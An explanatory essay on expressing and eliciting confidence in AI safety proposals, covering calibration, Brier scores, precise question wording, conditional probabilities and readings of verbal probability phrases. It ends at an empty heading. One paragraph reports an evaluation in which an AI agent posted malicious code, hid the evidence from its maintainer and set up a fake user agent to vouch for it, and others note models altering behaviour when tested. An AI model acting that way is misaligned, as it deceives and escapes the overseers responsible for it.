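# How AI safety researchers should express and elicit confidence in proposed solutions

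## What a statement of confidence is and why it matters in AI safety

A statement of confidence is a claim about how likely something is to be true. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often make such statements because other people have to decide whether to rely on a proposed safeguard before anyone knows if it works. They express their confidence in words, such as "promising" or "very unlikely", or in numbers.

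Two examples come from November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the write-up of a podcast discussion. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems. The version under discussion ends with AI more competent than any human expert.

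A listener can use Erdil's figure to decide how much to spend on precautions. A precaution that would fully prevent the harm from such an explosion is worth up to a fifth of that harm. A listener can also compare the figure with that of the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who put the chance above 50%, and check at the start of 2029 who was closer. In the transcript, however, Erdil says 10-20% over "the next three years", which runs to late 2029, and the event is the feedback loop itself. Anyone who wants to hold Erdil to the estimate has to choose which version to use.

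"High risk" supports much less. If November 2029 passes without a takeover, nobody will be able to tell from the phrase whether the warning was a bad one, because that result is quite possible at either a 15% or a 60% risk, and readers will have taken the phrase to mean different numbers. Christiano also gave a definition and a rough estimate. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and people who want to stop them are about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Asked how high the risk was, Christiano said it was hard to say, but "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

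A week later, on the podcast published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave an estimate for a shorter period. He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed without precautions. The first figure only roughly indicates which order of magnitude is nearer the truth, but Constantin (2026) put it in a headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reported the earlier coin-flip estimate more carefully, keeping the condition about pressing ahead as fast as possible. Someone who read only Field's article would have seen the word "high", without the numbers or conditions.

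### Alignment approaches and the people who rely on judgments about them

Those statements concern AI development as a whole. Researchers also make narrower ones, about whether a particular alignment approach will work. An alignment approach is a proposed method for making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

The best-known approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Another approach is to build more reliable graders of a model's work and to fix "reward hacks", which let a model score highly without doing what the task was meant to achieve. A third family of approaches uses formal verification, which requires an AI to deliver its work with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the work meets a specification.

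According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). This is a statement of confidence about alignment approaches, but it gives only an upper limit. The best approach could have a 45% chance of working or a 5% chance, and a funder choosing which research to pay for would want to know which.

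Developers need such judgments to decide whether to release a model, and some now publish them in risk reports. Governments need them to decide what to permit. In an older interview, Patel introduced Christiano as the person labs and governments ask for feedback on their safety plans, so a few people's opinions can carry a lot of weight. A working method is also only part of a good outcome. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) sketches how the alignment problem might be solved at a technical level and adds that non-technical aspects are also crucial. A researcher could reasonably be confident in a method but pessimistic about whether anyone will use it properly.

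### Probability as a degree of belief

Erdil's 20% is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person holds that a claim is true. It can't be a frequency, because the next three years will happen only once. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the intelligence explosion comes within those three years and nothing otherwise. If Erdil would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket at 20 pence, then Erdil's probability is 0.2.

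The bets also show why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.2 to an approach first failing in 2027, 0.2 to it first failing in 2028, and only 0.3 to it first failing in either year. A bettor can sell the researcher a £1 ticket on each year, for 40 pence in total, and buy from the researcher, for 30 pence, a £1 ticket that pays out if the approach first fails in either year. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 10 pence. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. It can't be made against someone whose probabilities follow the rules, which in this case require 0.4 for the two years together.

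Betting is an awkward way to measure beliefs about catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who bet on the world ending during the solar eclipse of August 1999. If he had won, he could not have spent the million pounds. A bet on AI takeover has the same problem. The usual fix is to ask what price a person considers fair for the bet, whether or not anyone places it.

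A bigger limitation is that the rules only ensure consistency. Someone can give 99.9% to an absurd claim without breaking them, provided that its denial gets 0.1%. The grounds for a number can also be private. The title of a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, gives the researcher Davidad's "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe for humanity from AI, as 5%. Davidad says he "can't even transfer" his evidence that current models are wise, and suggests that listeners talk to the models at length to get their own. His 5% may be an honest degree of belief, but a listener can check it only by asking how often his other probabilities have turned out right.

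Ramsey similarly asked what probability would be best for someone to give the conclusion that a toadstool is unwholesome, if they habitually infer this from its being yellow. His answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Ramsey was looking for what is now called calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated researcher gives many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true. Calibration is judged over many claims, so a single success or failure can't establish it.

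The standard way to score a track record comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters at the time could often do better by playing the scoring system than by writing down what they expected, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a score that would give them no reason to. In the form now common, it takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Someone who states 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false. A statement of 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so the figures in the 1950 paper are double these.)

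Because the error is squared, researchers get the lowest expected score by stating the confidence they actually have. If a researcher believes a claim to degree *q* but states *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what the researcher states, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who is 70% sure but says 100% to sound decisive can expect a score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for saying 70%.

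Erdil and Kokotajlo will get scores of this kind if somebody keeps the record. If we treat Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%" as 60%, Erdil would get 0.64 and Kokotajlo 0.16 if an intelligence explosion happens before 2029. Otherwise, Erdil would get 0.04 and Kokotajlo 0.36. One event would still be little evidence of how well either of them forecasts in general.

A forecaster can also easily be well calibrated without knowing anything useful. In Brier's illustration, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, or resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to those that turn out false. Here are three invented forecasters for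 ten days with rain on three of them.

| Stated chance of rain | What happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% on all ten days | Rain on 3 of 10 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 60% on five days, 0% on the other five | Rain on 3 of the first five, none of the others | Yes | 0.12 |
| 90% on the same five days, 0% on the other five | The same | No | 0.165 |

*How to measure metacognition* gives the standard way to break down such scores. The score equals the variance of the outcomes (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a term for resolution, which measures how well the forecasts sort the days by their chance of rain. Resolution lowers the score by 0.09 for both forecasters who can sort the days. Poor calibration adds 0.045 to the overconfident one's score, but the resulting 0.165 is still better than the 0.21 of the calibrated forecaster who always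 gives the base rate, the overall frequency of rain.

Brier's data look a bit like that overconfident forecaster's. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained about half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The highest stated chances were far too high, but they were still informative, and a reader who knew the record could have adjusted for the overconfidence.

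Ranking forecasters by calibration alone can put the worse one first. Suppose it rains on one of two days. A forecaster who says 50% on both days is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 90% on the wet day and 10% on the dry day strictly isn't, because it rained on all of the "90%" days, but everyone would prefer the second forecaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits the general point to the philosopher James Joyce. A serious assessment of experts therefore also measures discrimination, which is how well their forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) measured both qualities in more than 1,500 forecasts that one intelligence unit produced over about six years, and found that both were high. Professionals can evidently achieve both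 on questions with unclear answers, at least when the answers eventually become known.

### Why alignment is a hard case

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, and has thousands of earlier days to learn from. Nobody has yet tried to control an AI system far more capable than people, so there is no base rate to start from, and it isn't obvious what to use instead. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The chance that a man lives to 80 depends on whether we count him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. We could likewise count a new alignment approach among methods that improved today's chatbots, first attempts at a new kind of engineering, or cases of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the Toronto lectures, remarked there that nature offers few examples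 of the last. These classes would give very different starting probabilities.

The outcome may also come late, or never. An approach meant for superintelligence gets its real test only once superintelligence exists, and a bad enough failure may leave nobody to score the prediction. A successful warning also goes unscored. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if development continues at full speed, so it can't be scored if governments slow things down, as he hopes. Some claims may be impossible to check even afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a bet on an unverifiable claim can't reveal a person's probability for it, because the bettor has to consider whether the prize will ever be paid. "This model has the goals its developers intended" could turn out to be such a claim.

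Unlike the weather, AI systems can react to being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's warning that systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Field recounts a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, also described by Christiano, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task, hid the evidence from the human maintainer, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request. A clean test result is weaker evidence for a system capable of this than for a bridge. AI systems also keep changing, so a method's good record on this year's models may not hold for later ones. This is presumably why Christiano expects better graders to help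 for a few generations but doubts that they will be enough.

A speaker's stake may also affect the confidence they express. Erdil works for a company that builds frontier AI. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he spoke as a private citizen. A stake doesn't always lead to reassurance. Constantin reports Christiano's view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, which is an inconvenient position for someone on that board. But there is some evidence that researchers are too optimistic about their own work. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* found that authors overestimated their submissions' chances of acceptance on average, as did every demographic subgroup. Someone assessing an alignment approach they have worked on for years is probably inclined to the same optimism,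 with less prospect of being corrected than an author who knows a decision is coming.

Some alignment questions are easier to test. For example, researchers can provoke reward hacking in a small model, apply a fix, and count how often the reward hacking recurs within weeks. People who forecast such results can build a track record. It is much less clear how much a good record on these forecasts should raise trust in the same people's claims about superintelligence.

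## What the claim "this approach will work" has to specify

A researcher who says that a fix for reward hacking will work may mean that it will reduce the number of reward hacks in next month's experiment, or that it will keep a superintelligent system honest. If one researcher puts the chance of success at 80% and another puts it at 10%, they may disagree about AI, or they may agree and be estimating the chances of different outcomes. Nobody can tell which until both researchers specify the outcome they mean.

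Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, use the clairvoyant test to check whether a claim is specific enough. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, imagined a clairvoyant who knows the whole future, including every newspaper and instrument reading, but has no judgment. A claim passes the test if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what anyone meant by it.

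"The new grader will catch most serious reward hacks" fails the clairvoyant test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which model the grader is checking, how many hacks count as "most", and what makes one serious. This version passes: "Of the transcripts that two named reviewers mark as reward hacks in the developer's March 2027 audit, the grader will have flagged at least 90%." The reviewers still have to judge what counts as a reward hack, but the clairvoyant only needs to know which transcripts they will mark and which of those the grader will have flagged.

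### System, failure, period and effort

Since AI systems keep changing, the claim has to specify how capable the AI is. The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) isn't specific enough, because its definitions differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) defined it for 111 AI experts as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports on a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), defines it as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article describes this standard as "top human performance",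 which is higher. AI could meet one of these definitions years before another.

Failure could mean that one reward hack slips past a grader, or that AI systems take over. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" for existential catastrophe, for extinction and for permanent disempowerment. But it describes one survey's average answer as a 14.4% "extinction risk", even though the survey question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expects humanity to survive without any say in its future would give a much lower probability if the question covered only extinction.

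The period matters because small risks add up. If a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing each year, independently of earlier years, it has a 95% chance of lasting one year and a 60% chance of lasting ten. Two researchers with the same belief could therefore say "95% safe" and "60% safe" because they have different periods in mind.

The claim also has to specify how much effort people will put into the approach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines a task as "feasible" for AI if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. By that standard, an alignment approach could be feasible today but never protect anyone, because it is too slow or expensive for any developer to adopt.

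### Conditional and unconditional claims

A conditional probability gives the chance that a method works if someone uses it. An unconditional probability also has to allow for the chance that nobody does:

P(used and works) = P(used) × P(works, if used)

A method with a 60% chance of working if used, and a 20% chance of being used, has a 12% chance of being used and working. The same researcher may tell a funder 60% and a government 12%, depending on whether the claim assumes the method is used.

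Reports of a conditional forecast can easily drop the condition. LEAP asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast, without the "if". For someone who gave exactly those two answers, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their chance would reach 50% in the year when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%. That year is probably in the late 2050s, because the median expert's conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065.

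A method's success rate among developers who choose to use it can differ from its success rate when everyone has to use it. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that with the method, careful developers succeed 60% of the time and careless ones 20%. If nine in ten of the developers who adopt it voluntarily are careful, the success rate among users is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. If a regulator makes everyone use it, the rate is 40%. The claim "it works 56% of the time when developers use it" would be true of voluntary users but would mislead a regulator deciding whether to make the method compulsory. Neither figure shows how much the method helps, because that depends on how often the same developers would succeed without it.

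The clairvoyant test is also hard to apply to conditional claims. If nobody ever uses the method, someone who knows only the actual future can't say whether it would have worked. Forecasters usually cancel the question if the condition isn't met, just as a bookmaker refunds bets on a race that doesn't take place.

### Three questions about scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check alone. The term is a poor basis for a survey question. In Severin Field's survey, 58% of the AI experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Specialists could take it to mean any of several methods, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges which is right.

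"Scalable oversight will work" could become any of these questions, and many others:

- *Experiment.* By the end of 2027, will a published experiment with at least 200 non-expert judges find that those who watch a debate answer at least 10 percentage points more questions correctly than those who consult a single copy of the same model? The model must have come out in 2027, and experts must have settled the answers beforehand.
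- *Deployment.* If Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI announces before 2030 that debate is its main check on safety research done by AI, will the first to do so pass an outside audit of the following year? To pass, the auditors must publish a report before 2032 that lists no case in which the AI sabotaged research and the human judges approved it. If no report appears, the answer is no.
- *Adoption and success.* Will one of those three companies make that announcement before 2030, and will the first to do so pass that audit?

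A researcher could reasonably answer 80%, 35% and 7%. The first figure is high because many teams can try the experiment and one good result is enough. The second is lower because, in deployment, the AI may be trying to mislead its judges and a single successful sabotage would count as failure. If the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of the announcement, the third is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07.

The same person could sincerely say that scalable oversight will probably work, that it probably won't, and that it almost certainly won't, depending on what they mean by "work". If a colleague takes "work" to mean "be adopted" and says 7%, they could argue at length before finding that they agree.

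People can still disagree when they share an exact definition. Severin Field gave every respondent the same definition of AGI, and they still fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 on the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Safety researchers averaged 1.29, though there were only about ten of them. The two camps would probably also differ on the deployment question, but writing it out at least lets them see that they disagree about how AI systems will behave, not about what "work" means.

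### How much wording moves the answers

The best evidence comes from Grace and colleagues, who put different versions of a question to different random groups of researchers in late 2023. They asked about the risk of catastrophe in three ways:

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
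| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher probability on average, as in the 2022 survey (a mean of 20.5%, compared with 15.7% for all the ways combined). The gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Perhaps describing how the disaster happens makes it easier to imagine. The effect of the 100-year limit is smaller and could be due to chance.

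According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey were variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. A reporter who chose the survey's question about control instead could have written 10%.

The questions about automation produced a much bigger gap. The respondents' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every *occupation*, it reaches 50% in 2116. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart, but list several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about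 occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers will adopt the machines, although the wording excluded this.

How a question is asked can change the answer even when the claim stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance that AI can do every task within a given number of years, and the other half for the number of years until that chance reaches a given level. Both formats elicit points on the same probability curve, but one put the 50% point 34 years away and the other 17. They also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events.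 The clairvoyant test doesn't catch this problem, because both versions of the question pass it.

Some gaps between surveys have little to do with wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who answered the extinction question with the word "unimpeded" added and ranges to choose from. Their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to the added word.

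### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers made this kind of mistake themselves. Their survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and their first report, in late 2025, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

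Two panellists can both predict that 23% of the panel will call AI progress rapid while holding very different beliefs about AI. One may think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and that the panel will be unanimous either way, so the expected share is 23%. The other may think rapid progress is practically impossible but that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid anyway.

Readers spotted the problem and the organisers corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The number is still not fully reliable, since at least one respondent said he had misread the question, and others may have too. The organisers had a good reason to ask about votes, because votes can be counted and the forecasts scored even if people never agree on whether progress was "rapid". LEAP's later question about AGI also relies on the panel's verdict, but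 it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The answer still depends partly on what respondents think of their fellow panellists.

### Promise is not a probability of success

Funders often want to know which approaches are promising, and a high rating can look like confidence that an approach will work. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts rated areas of AI safety and security research they knew by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The "importance" statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. The "tractability" statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. An area's promise score is its average importance score multiplied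 by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25.

Debate scored 14.35. Eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get a model to report what it knows, scored 13.81. Iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to match what a person can do with help from earlier versions, scored 12.89. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI, scored 10.07.

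Dividing debate's score by 25 and reporting a 57% chance of success would be wrong, because the importance statement assumes success and the tractability statement is about progress, which may fall far short of success. An expert who gives debate a 2% chance of ever controlling superintelligence could strongly agree with both statements and award it the full 25. The score also doesn't start from zero, and an area that everyone rates as neutral gets 9.

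Multiplying the ratings also hides why an area scored as it did. Hardening the access controls around AI systems and building verifiable AI architectures both scored 13.06. The experts rated access controls very important but hard to advance with $10 million (4.75 and 2.75), and rated verifiable architectures more evenly (3.92 and 3.33). The top score of 21.25, for research on how abilities emerge as models grow, is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. That may suit a funder with $10 million and two years, but a developer can't use the ranking to decide which safeguard to rely on.

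*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked members of an online forum how far they agreed with specific claims, such as "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. One respondent objected that no current approach will work, and that whatever does will look completely different. The organisers replied that this counts as disagreement. People who think later training is enough also disagree with the claim, so some of the most hopeful and the most pessimistic respondents belong at the same end of the scale. Others disputed what "alignment" and "partially aligned" meant, and whether "will" was too strong. The organisers said they had deliberately left "robust alignment" vague so that answers would include people's views of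 how hard alignment is.

For the next round, their research group, CaML, told people to treat the percentage of agreement as a probability and added footnotes to define terms. One reader still declined to answer because his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. He wanted to know, for example, whether the claim that benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) will become useless meant 90% of them or 99.9%, and how useless. The results may still show which topics divide people, especially if the polls continue, but an average of 60% agreement would be hard to interpret as a 60% chance of any specific outcome.

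### What exact questions leave out

One objection to exact questions is that they can miss what people care about, which is whether AI will be safe. The questions that pass the clairvoyant test are about audits, experiments and votes, and a researcher could answer all of them correctly but still be wrong about safety. Exact questions are also long, and CaML's organisers pointed out that added clarification can make a poll less accessible.

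This is a good reason to ask several questions and say what each one leaves out. The experiment question reveals little about an AI that is trying to fool its judges. The deployment question misses any sabotage that the auditors also miss, and anything that happens after the first year. The question about adoption and success covers only three companies and doesn't account for the possibility that something other than debate keeps their systems safe. Researchers can also ask the vague question alongside these, as one critic of the LEAP question suggested, though nobody will be able to score the answer.

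It helps to ask how the experiment's result would change the researcher's estimate for the audit. Suppose our researcher would put the chance of passing the audit at 40% if the experiment succeeds and 15% if it fails. These figures fit the earlier answers, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. A funder can also see from them that a failed experiment would be a serious warning, while a success would barely change the researcher's mind. If the two figures were 36% and 31%, the experiment would be easy to score, but the funder would learn almost nothing from it about whether debate will hold up in deployment.

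## How differently people read words for probability

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's own figure was about 65%. This came as a shock, because the planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

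In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls asking the other members of the Board of National Estimates what odds they had in mind when they all agreed to the wording of an estimate. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, even though some twenty specialists had worked on the text and an interagency committee had given it a final review. Kent writes that he worried more about the writers misunderstanding each other than about the reader misunderstanding them. It was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on phrases but not on what they meant.

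AI safety researchers can sign a joint statement without finding out that they disagree about it. If it calls loss of control "a serious possibility", someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% can both sign it honestly.

### How far readings spread

Kent's story rests on a few colleagues and his own memory. His colleague David Wark collected better data. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports answers from 240 intelligence analysts and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked it as having no suitable number. The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark's main test for consensus was whether at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common answer.

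Only 16 of the 41 expressions passed, and "serious possibility" wasn't among them. The analysts' answers for it had two peaks, and just 49% came within 10 points of the most common value, 60%. But the analysts largely agreed about "almost certainly", "probably" and "unlikely". The policy officers tended to read phrases as less probable than the analysts did. For example, they most often put "highly likely" at 80%, while the analysts most often put it at 90%.

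The largest recent dataset comes from a public online quiz, described in Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, in which more than 5,000 people typed a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) tabulates the answers of 5,174 of them. These respondents chose to take the quiz and were mostly well-educated native English speakers, many in Britain or the United States. They are therefore a poor sample of the public, but are probably quite like the people who read AI safety reports.

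| Phrase | Wark's analysts: most common answer | Share within 10 points of it | Kucharski's quiz: median | Middle 80% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain(ly) | 90% | 99% | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Might (happen) | 50% | 66% | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | – | – |
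| Realistic possibility | – | – | 60% | 25–80% |

The typical readings have barely changed in sixty years, although the first group were intelligence professionals and the second were internet volunteers. Readers disagree about "realistic possibility" about as widely as Kent's colleagues did about "serious possibility". Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British intelligence analysts still use the phrase, with an official meaning of 40–50%.

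Thimons concludes that our words for probability are reliable near certainty, because almost everyone puts "almost certain" in the nineties. This is much less reassuring for claims about safety. If a developer calls a safeguard "almost certain" to hold, the middle 80% of readers take the chance of failure to be anywhere from 1% to 10%. For "highly unlikely", the range is even wider, from 1% to 20%. A reader at the top of that range should be willing to pay 20 times as much for a precaution as a reader at the bottom. The range for "likely" spans more percentage points, but its top is less than one and a half times its bottom.

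Carelessness explains little of this variation. Kucharski suspects that some people misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", but their answers would be around 90%, far outside the range. However, the quiz gives only a coarse picture, because more than half of all answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5.

People don't read opposite phrases as mirror images either. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected readings of 41 phrases from 188 people, who put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, not the 21% that would mirror it. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) reports a similar pattern for 18 expressions, except those that use the word "chance". In Kucharski's quiz, the medians were 90% for "highly likely" and 5% for "highly unlikely". By those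 medians, a developer who calls a safeguard "highly unlikely to fail" instead of "highly likely to hold" halves the apparent risk of failure from 10% to 5% without any new evidence.

People also read words for amounts differently. Wark's respondents most often took a "significant" portion to mean 20–50%, but about a third refused to give any range. For "many", 40% refused, and the most common answer was 10 to 1,000. A claim that a method will "probably" prevent "many" failures is therefore vague about both the likelihood and the number of failures.

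### The range in one person's head

A survey that records one number per phrase makes each reader's interpretation look more precise than it is. To measure this vagueness, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people pairs of spinners, each with part of its area marked to represent a probability. They asked which spinner a word such as "doubtful" described better, and by how much. From many of these judgments they worked out a membership function for each person and word, which gives every probability a value between 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) and 1 (it definitely fits). The values aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to 1.

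Suppose that for one reader "unlikely" has a membership of 1 at 10%, 0.8 at 20%, 0.5 at 30%, 0.2 at 40%, and zero elsewhere. These numbers are invented. One way to find the centre of the word's meaning is to average the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each:

*W* = Σ *p* × μ(*p*) / Σ μ(*p*) = 0.49 / 2.5 ≈ 0.20

Here *p* is a probability and μ(*p*) is its membership. The reader's best example of "unlikely" is 10%, but the centre of the range they would accept is about 20%. If asked for a single number, they could reasonably give either.

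Wallsten and colleagues tested whether the functions were meaningful by having the same people judge which of two words better described a given spinner. The functions predicted those judgments well. They differed a lot between people but were stable for each person, so much of the spread in the surveys must reflect real differences in how people use the words.

*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) covers this and later work. When people gave the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could stand for, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". The functions showing how well a phrase fits each probability also varied in shape. For "unlikely", 67% of them peaked at some middle value, while 25% only fell as the probability rose. People whose function only falls think "unlikely" fits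 a one-in-a-thousand risk perfectly well, but people whose function peaks in the middle may think such a risk deserves a stronger phrase, and take plain "unlikely" to mean that the risk is bigger.

The same person may also use a phrase differently from one occasion to the next. When 20 people described 11 spinner probabilities in their own words, they used 111 different phrases. They described the spinners repeatedly, and in about half of the cases the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people.

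Kucharski's quiz also asked people which of two phrases conveys a higher probability. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's model Claude produced without human direction but with its code shown, compares those choices with the numbers the same people gave for each phrase. People chose the phrase they gave the higher number 99% of the time when their two numbers were more than 40 points apart, but only 73% of the time when the numbers were within 5 points. They chose "likely" over "probable" just 53% of the time, so a researcher who writes "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next can't expect readers to notice a difference.

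Stable differences between people are easier to deal with than shifts in how one person interprets a phrase. Dhami and Wallsten (2005) found that although people's vocabularies differ enormously, phrases ranked the same in two people's lists mean similar things. A funder who relies on one researcher's judgments could therefore ask that researcher to rank their usual phrases, and learn to translate them. Most readers never do this, perhaps because they don't see the need. When Brun and Teigen asked doctors for a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' readings of a phrase, the ranges contained less than 65% of them on average.

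### How the event changes the word

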